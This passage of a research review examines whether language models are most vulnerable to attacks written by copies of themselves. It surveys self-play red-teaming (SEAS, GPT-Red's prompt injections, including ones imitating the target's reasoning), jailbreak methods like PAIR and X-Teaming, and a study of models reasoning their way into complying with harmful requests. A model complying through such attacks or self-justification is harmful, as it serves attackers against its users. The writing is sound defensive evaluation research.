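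Even so, a judge creates a false self-attack advantage only if it treats self-attacks differently from other attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, warns of a conflict of interest when a model judges replies by its own family. A judge that is too lenient on harmful replies from its own family would report fewer successful attacks and make the family look safer. This bias would apply whoever wrote the attacks, so it would largely cancel out when self-attacks are compared with other attacks on the same model.

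A judge that scores how useful a harmful reply is could make the opposite error, because a preference for familiar prose could raise the score. This bias would affect all attacks on the same target, unless self-attacks drew replies in a particularly familiar style or the judge also read the attacks.

Safety benchmarks have found little sign of family favouritism, though their checks are limited. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests risks to children, found no strong pattern of judge models reporting fewer failures for their own families. This comparison can miss a bias if some families really are safer, so detecting leniency requires several judges to score the same reply. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical answers, Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

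*MHSafeEval* (2026) took that approach with models acting as mental-health counsellors. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged the same replies. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of replies by GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those by Gemini 2.5. The paper treats the similar rates as evidence against favouritism, because it expects favouritism to raise agreement about OpenAI's models. But if each judge was more lenient towards its own family, the two would disagree more about both families, and the rates could still be similar. Comparing how often each judge called each family's replies harmful would be more informative.

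A biased judge is unlikely to explain the strongest evidence on self-attacks. A person scored the self-attacks by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had high success rates. The Gemini attack matrix and the reworded film reviews used fixed rules for scoring, and neither showed a self-attack advantage.

### Are models persuaded most by their own arguments?

Harmless arguments can test familiarity and recognition without involving refusal training. In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had nine open models write arguments for or against propaganda statements, using 18 invented personas. Each model also played a sceptic who answered five questions about a statement before and after reading an argument. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero if the answers do not change.

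Mistral Nemo and Phi-3-mini both scored 0.25 when reading their own arguments, while Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.01. Roy suggests that Mistral and Phi-3 respond well to reasoning in their own style, but both responded strongly to nearly every author, with typical scores of 0.23 to 0.26. They also scored 0.25 when reading each other's arguments, so their double difference is zero.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Phi-3 give almost the same result. DeepSeek's arguments scored 0.04 on DeepSeek and 0.26 on Phi-3, while Phi-3's scored 0.04 on DeepSeek and 0.25 on Phi-3. The double difference is −0.01. These calculations use rounded averages, so they could miss a small effect. The score counts any change of opinion, even one away from the author's position.

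In Roy's experiment, persuasion depended much more on how easily the reader changed its answers than on which model wrote the argument. Average scores ranged from about 0.04 to 0.25 across readers, while the most persuasive author scored only about 26% higher than the least persuasive. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with seven other models, some tested both with and without written reasoning. Weaker models were easier to persuade, but more capable models were not much better at persuading. A high self-persuasion score therefore mostly reflects how easy that model is to persuade.

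A model's own reasoning can also lead it to comply with a harmful request within a single reply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless reasoning tasks often recognised that they should refuse a harmful request, then produced reasons to help anyway. No outside text had to persuade the model, so this is only an analogy for a self-attack. Researchers could test whether authorship matters by replacing the model's reasoning with another model's and checking whether the original model complied as often.

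### Do models do better on questions they wrote?

Developers also use language models to write test questions, and a model may score too well on a test it wrote itself. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined this with seven models. It divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven on the same test to get a relative score, so that an easy test would not inflate the result. A model's self-advantage is its relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a test written by people.

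They then tried to find the cause by changing one part of the test at a time. For example, to measure the effect of wording, they kept the original answers but had each model paraphrase the human-written questions.

| What came from the model under test | Advantage in mathematics | Advantage in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
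| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The parts overlap and do not add up to the total. Most of the advantage came from the answer key, because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test. The model's own wording helped very little. If the average accuracy were 60%, an advantage of 0.021 would be just over one percentage point.

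*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study of translation, separated the effect of writing the test from the effect of judging it. Three models each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, and all three then translated every text into English. An independent metric ranked the three translations of each text, and then the models ranked them. The table shows how many places each model gained on its own texts, compared with its average rank on the other models' texts.

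| Model | Independent metric ranks the translations | Model that wrote the test ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The average gain was 0.15 places in the ranking with the independent metric and 0.37 when the model was also the judge, so more than half of the 0.37 came from the model's judging. Differences in test difficulty cannot explain the gains, because the same three ranks were assigned for every text.

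The remaining advantage may depend on the choice of languages. In two of them, Bemba and Aymara, the models wrote repetitive text. Long runs of repetition appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts in these languages, and models translated such texts better when they had written them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues expect much weaker effects in languages that models know well, so the result may be weak evidence about attacks in English.

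Two studies from 2024 found no advantage for a model's own questions. In *ProMQA* (2024), people checked the questions and scored the answers, and models did no better on questions they had written. However, the models wrote the questions from text alone and answered them using images as well. *HypoTermQA* (2024) is closer to an attack, because its questions contain invented terms that can lead a model to make things up. Both GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B did better on Llama2's questions than on GPT-3.5's, which suggests that GPT-3.5's questions were harder in general. The models used as judges also favoured their own answers, so the scores don't cleanly measure how well each model writes questions.

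If a model understands its own text better than other text, self-attacks could become either more or less successful. The model should mislabel fewer of its own reworded film reviews, which would make those attacks less successful. But it might also follow a planted instruction more exactly, which would make a prompt injection more successful. In a jailbreak, better understanding could help the model see the hidden purpose or give a more competent harmful answer.

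### A direct test

Researchers could test these explanations together by having several models of similar ability write attacks and harmless arguments without feedback. Each model would then be tested as a target on all the texts and, in separate sessions, rate them without knowing who wrote them. The researchers would also record each text's perplexity for each target. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a similar method for judges. It records the probability a judge assigns to each answer and checks how much of the judge's preference for its own model family this explains.

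For attacks, the additive model on the log-odds scale would become

$$\log\frac{s(i,j)}{1-s(i,j)}=m+a_i+t_j+p\,[i=j]+\beta\,\ell_{ij},$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log-perplexity of author $i$'s attacks for target $j$, and $p$ is the self-attack advantage that remains after allowing for it. If familiarity explains the advantage, $p$ should fall towards zero when the researchers add the last term, and $\beta$ should be negative. If $p$ hardly changes, they could compare it with each model's blind ratings to see whether the models that most favour their own text are also the most vulnerable to their own attacks.

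That comparison would still only show a correlation. A stronger test would change self-preference directly. Researchers could do this by applying the steering vectors of Barzdukas and colleagues to the model while it is the target. Those vectors also reversed many justified choices, so the researchers would have to check that attacks by other authors and ordinary harmless requests still had the same effect as before.

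## Should developers test a model with a copy of itself?

A developer with a release date can't wait for those experiments, but a copy of the model is always available. Even if the copy has no special insight into the target's weaknesses, it improves along with the target, while fixed test sets become less useful as models improve. Self-play builds on this by making the attacks part of training. One model, or two copies of it, alternately learns to attack and to resist attacks, so progress in one role makes the other harder.

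### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model as both attacker and target. Each game starts with a request from a collection that is half harmful and half harmless. As attacker, the model reasons in private, then rewrites a harmful request to look innocent while keeping its purpose, or a harmless one to look suspicious. As target, the same model sees only the rewritten request, reasons in private and replies. A separate classifier then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

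The target gains one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing only when it should. It loses the same amount for each one it gets wrong, and the attacker's score is the target's with the sign flipped. If each reward is worth one point, the scores are as follows.

| Rewritten request | Reply | Target's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
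| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If every request were harmful, a target that refused everything would earn the maximum score. Because half are harmless, that strategy averages one point per game, while a perfect target averages two. Smaller rewards encourage the attacker to preserve the purpose of the original request and encourage both roles to keep their reasoning separate from their output. Training then uses the scores from both roles to adjust the model's single set of parameters.

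Liu and colleagues also analyze a simplified version of the game, in which a refusal scores zero and a harmful reply scores below zero. They prove that the target never gives a harmful reply at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The target could refuse everything and score zero, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero. If any request drew a harmful reply, the attacker could send that request every time and push the average below zero.

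The proof assumes an attacker that finds the worst request among all possible texts, but a real attacker learns only from what it tries. If the model never tries some type of attack, any weakness to that attack never affects the scores, and the target gets no training on it. The guarantee also covers only what the classifier counts as harmful.

Tests with outside attackers can reveal such gaps. Liu and colleagues used three automated attack methods that were not part of the training. PAIR revises a single message, AutoDAN searches for effective wording, and X-Teaming spreads its attack over several messages, which GPT-4o plans and a Qwen model writes. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent before and after self-play.

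| Target | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 → 62 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 → 80 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76 → 66 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

All nine rates fell, so the models learned to resist more than their own attacks. X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time, perhaps because each training game had only one message and one reply, so the models got no practice with longer conversations.

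For comparison, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-14B on a fixed set of attacks. On adversarial requests from the collection that supplied the training material, the original model failed 74.2% of the time, the model trained on fixed attacks 50.5% and the self-play model 37.2%. The researchers didn't report how the model trained on fixed attacks did against the three outside methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement against those methods required self-play.

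### An attacker that keeps pace

Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, built two separate models from Llama 3 8B, training one to write attacks and the other, the target, to follow ordinary instructions. In each of three rounds, they trained the attacker to favour texts that had drawn unsafe replies and the target to favour its own safe replies. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 judged every reply. They then tested every version of the attacker on every version of the target, with these success rates in per cent:

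| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

Over two rounds of safety training, the original attacker's success rate fell from 54.9% to 6.3%. When attacker and target had trained for the same number of rounds, however, the rate barely changed at first (54.9%, 59.0% and 51.5%), because both had improved. A developer who saw only the matched figures would conclude that the safety training had achieved nothing.

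The final target looks much safer on fixed tests than against its training partner. It failed on 74.0% of the final attacker's texts, but on 7.0% of the test items from Diao and colleagues and on 5.1% and 2.5% of two outside collections. Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B did better on all three fixed tests, with failure rates of 5.5%, 2.0% and 1.6%. The attackers also became more successful against Llama 3 70B, which took no part in the training, so they hadn't learned only weaknesses specific to their partner. But Llama 3 70B is closely related to that partner, so this result is little evidence about unrelated models.

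### Self-play at OpenAI

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI to train a model, also called GPT-Red, to write attacks, mainly prompt injections. Training started from the parameters of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. In each training game, the attacker may edit one untrusted item that the target will read, such as an email or a web page. It can try drafts on the target before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if that version achieves the attacker's goal, but nothing if it breaks the rules about what a real attacker could control. The target earns rewards for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

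OpenAI's post *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, a model trained to attack, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.5, which did not have this extra training, did about as well as the humans when it had no access to the target. With access it did better, but still worse than GPT-Red. On ten data-theft tasks against an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks and stalled on the harder ones. An ordinary copy of a model is therefore a weaker test than a copy trained to attack.

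OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The results depend on which attacks the test used:

- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes as the user.
- GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4%.
- On attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, including the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test.

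Most of these attacks still came from GPT-Red, whose texts had helped to train the target. The outside evidence is two collections of human-written attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack from the 2025 competition once they had corrected one scoring error, and that it did much better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a collection from an online game. But the people who wrote these attacks had never seen GPT-5.6. Kurakin and colleagues found that recent Gemini models also resist nearly all replayed competition attacks, yet attacks written by Gemini 4 Argon diverted them. A better outside test would let a strong attacker from another developer adapt its texts to GPT-5.6.

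An early version of GPT-Red discovered prompt injections that imitated the target model's own reasoning. They succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. They also worked on a wide range of other models, so writing them didn't require a copy of the target.

### When the attacker finds only one way in

An attacker can reach a high success rate by using the same weakness repeatedly, as happened when Perez and colleagues trained Gopher with reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and that training an attacker against a fixed target made it less effective against other models. They got more variety by training against many targets with different strengths. When they trained one attacker on nine fixed models and replayed its successful texts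 across the group, the texts often failed on models other than the one they had worked on.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, examined where the narrowing begins. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, so these were not copies. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Training then gave each attack a weight of

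$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the 16 attacks. If four succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The weight doesn't depend on whether an attack resembles the others, so there is no reward for trying something new.

Tava compared a target that trained alongside the attacker, one that stayed frozen, and one that trained alongside an attacker with half the usual learning rate. To measure diversity, it converted each attack into a list of numbers that reflects the attack's meaning, then calculated the average distance between the lists for attacks on the same request.

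| Measure | Target also trains | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 iterations, relative to the start | 89% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Diversity after 24 iterations, relative to the start | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Average distance after 24 iterations (0.211 at the start) | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.151 |
| Share of attacks with the most common opening, iterations 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

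When the target was also being trained, the attacks still converged on one pattern, but later. The attacks that became rare still worked. Over the last six iterations of that setup, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others succeeded 52% of the time. That modest lead was enough for one pattern to become dominant. If a developer fixes the weakness behind that pattern, many of the other attacks may still work.

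Tava ran each set-up only once, and chance had a large influence early on. After two iterations of identical treatment, the diversity scores of the first two set-ups already differed by 16 percentage points. Longer attacks also explain part of the decline in diversity. After adjusting for length, diversity at the end was 68% of its starting value when the target was also being trained and 57% when it was frozen.

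Liu and colleagues report better results from self-play. When they trained an attacker against a fixed target, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The two studies may differ because Liu and colleagues updated the target more thoroughly (each of Tava's target updates had only about 12 training steps), or because Tava's experiment ran long enough for the attacks to become less varied.

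The self-play attacks were also less familiar to the original model, with a perplexity of 24.74, compared with 8.62 for attacks from an attacker trained against a fixed target. The fixed-target attacker kept a higher success rate, but its target never learned to resist, so the comparison doesn't show that familiarity helped.

Narrowing is a risk of training any attacker for success alone. It is unknown whether using a copy makes it worse, because neither study compares a copy with an equally capable, unrelated attacker. But a copy can't write attacks that depend on something the model doesn't know. If the model writes a language badly, for example, its copy will be a poor guide to attacks in that language.

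### How the choice of attacker skews comparisons

Testing each model with a copy of itself can make comparisons between models unfair, because each target faces a different attacker. In the Gemini matrix, 3.7 Flash and Argon diverted themselves at similar rates, but Argon diverted 3.7 Flash about five times as often as it diverted itself.

Using one outside attacker for every model removes that problem, but the attacker may have trained against some of the models being compared. Reflection, for example, had outside companies such as Gray Swan test its open model Beam's resistance to attacks before release (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). If the attacker in such a test had trained against Claude models, say, a comparison between Beam and Claude would need caution.

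Such training could bias the comparison in either direction. The attacker might have learned weaknesses specific to Claude models, which would give it a source advantage on those models and make Beam look relatively safe. But if a developer has trained its newer models on the same attacker's texts, those models will look unusually robust, as GPT-5.6 does against GPT-Red. Suppose two models would each fail on 30% of attacks from an unfamiliar attacker. If an attacker's training raises the failure rate on one of them by 15 points, the measured rates will be 45% and 30%. If the first model's developer then trains on those attacks and cuts its rate to 5%, the ranking reverses, although the two models may still be equally vulnerable to other attackers.

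A published success rate should come with the attacker's history, including which models it trained against and which models later trained on its attacks. Using several attackers with different histories also helps, because if the ranking of the tested models changes from one attacker to another, the choice of attacker matters.

### Small models as an early warning

If attacks transfer between models, a developer can also use other models to protect the target after release. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending each prompt to small "draft" models before the large model answers. The draft models have between 125 million and one billion parameters and quickly produce several replies. A safety classifier then uses the prompt and these replies to determine whether to block the prompt, since a harmful reply can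 reveal a purpose that the prompt hides.

The researchers compared their safeguard with Llama Guard 2. The safeguard reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with a classifier that read only the prompt, and by 17.38% compared with one that also read the large model's reply. It was also faster than the second classifier, cutting the time from prompt to response by about 97% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the other two. The reductions in missed jailbreaks varied widely, with standard deviations of 32.92% and 44.65%, so the safeguard probably did worse than the slower classifier in some cases.

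The proposal would be weaker if attacks worked only on the model they were made for. Suppose a jailbreak produces a harmful reply from a draft model 10% of the time. At least one of 15 independent drafts will then be harmful in about 79% of cases. At a rate of 1%, that falls to 14%. Cai and colleagues found that transfer rates varied, but that the share of unsafe drafts still differed recognisably between harmful and harmless prompts. This difference can occur without the two models sharing a specific weakness, since a small model with poor safeguards may comply with almost any harmful request it can interpret.

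The jailbreaks came from three methods, and only PAIR has a language model write the text from scratch. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks that a large model writes against itself. A developer considering this safeguard could add such attacks to the test and check whether the draft models miss them more often.

### Choosing the attackers for a test

A test plan should include the strongest attacker available, whoever developed it, because stronger models generally attack better. It should also include a copy of the target, preferably one trained to attack, since anyone who can use the model may be able to make it attack itself. At least one capable attacker should come from another developer and take no part in the target's training. Human testers are still useful because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, they may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI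 plans to keep using human and third-party testers alongside it.

The attackers need equal budgets and the same test cases, and all of them should be able to adapt to the target. The developer should also keep an older attacker unchanged and run it on every new version of the model. The *SEAS* matrix shows that testing with a fixed attacker reveals progress that testing with a copy can miss. The developer still needs the newest attacker, because a model that resists older attacks may fail against newer ones.

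A copy of the model is worth including if it finds failures that other attackers miss, and success rates alone don't show this. Suppose an outside attacker succeeds on 60 of 100 test cases and a copy succeeds on 30. If 28 of those 30 are among the outside attacker's 60, the copy has found only 2 new failures. If only 10 are, it has found 20, which makes it valuable despite its lower success rate. A developer should therefore record which cases each attacker breaks and group the successful attacks by type, so that hundreds of versions of one trick don't count as broad coverage.

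If someone has checked the replies and repeated the attacks, a high self-attack score proves that the model has weaknesses a copy can exploit. It doesn't show that the copy was better at finding them than another attacker would have been. A low score indicates low risk only from that attacker, with that budget and on those test cases. If the attacker succeeds in none of 100 independent cases, its true success rate is probably below about 3%, but another attacker may do much better. In the Gemini matrix, none of the Flash models diverted Argon, but a copy of Argon sometimes did, because it was also the strongest attacker.
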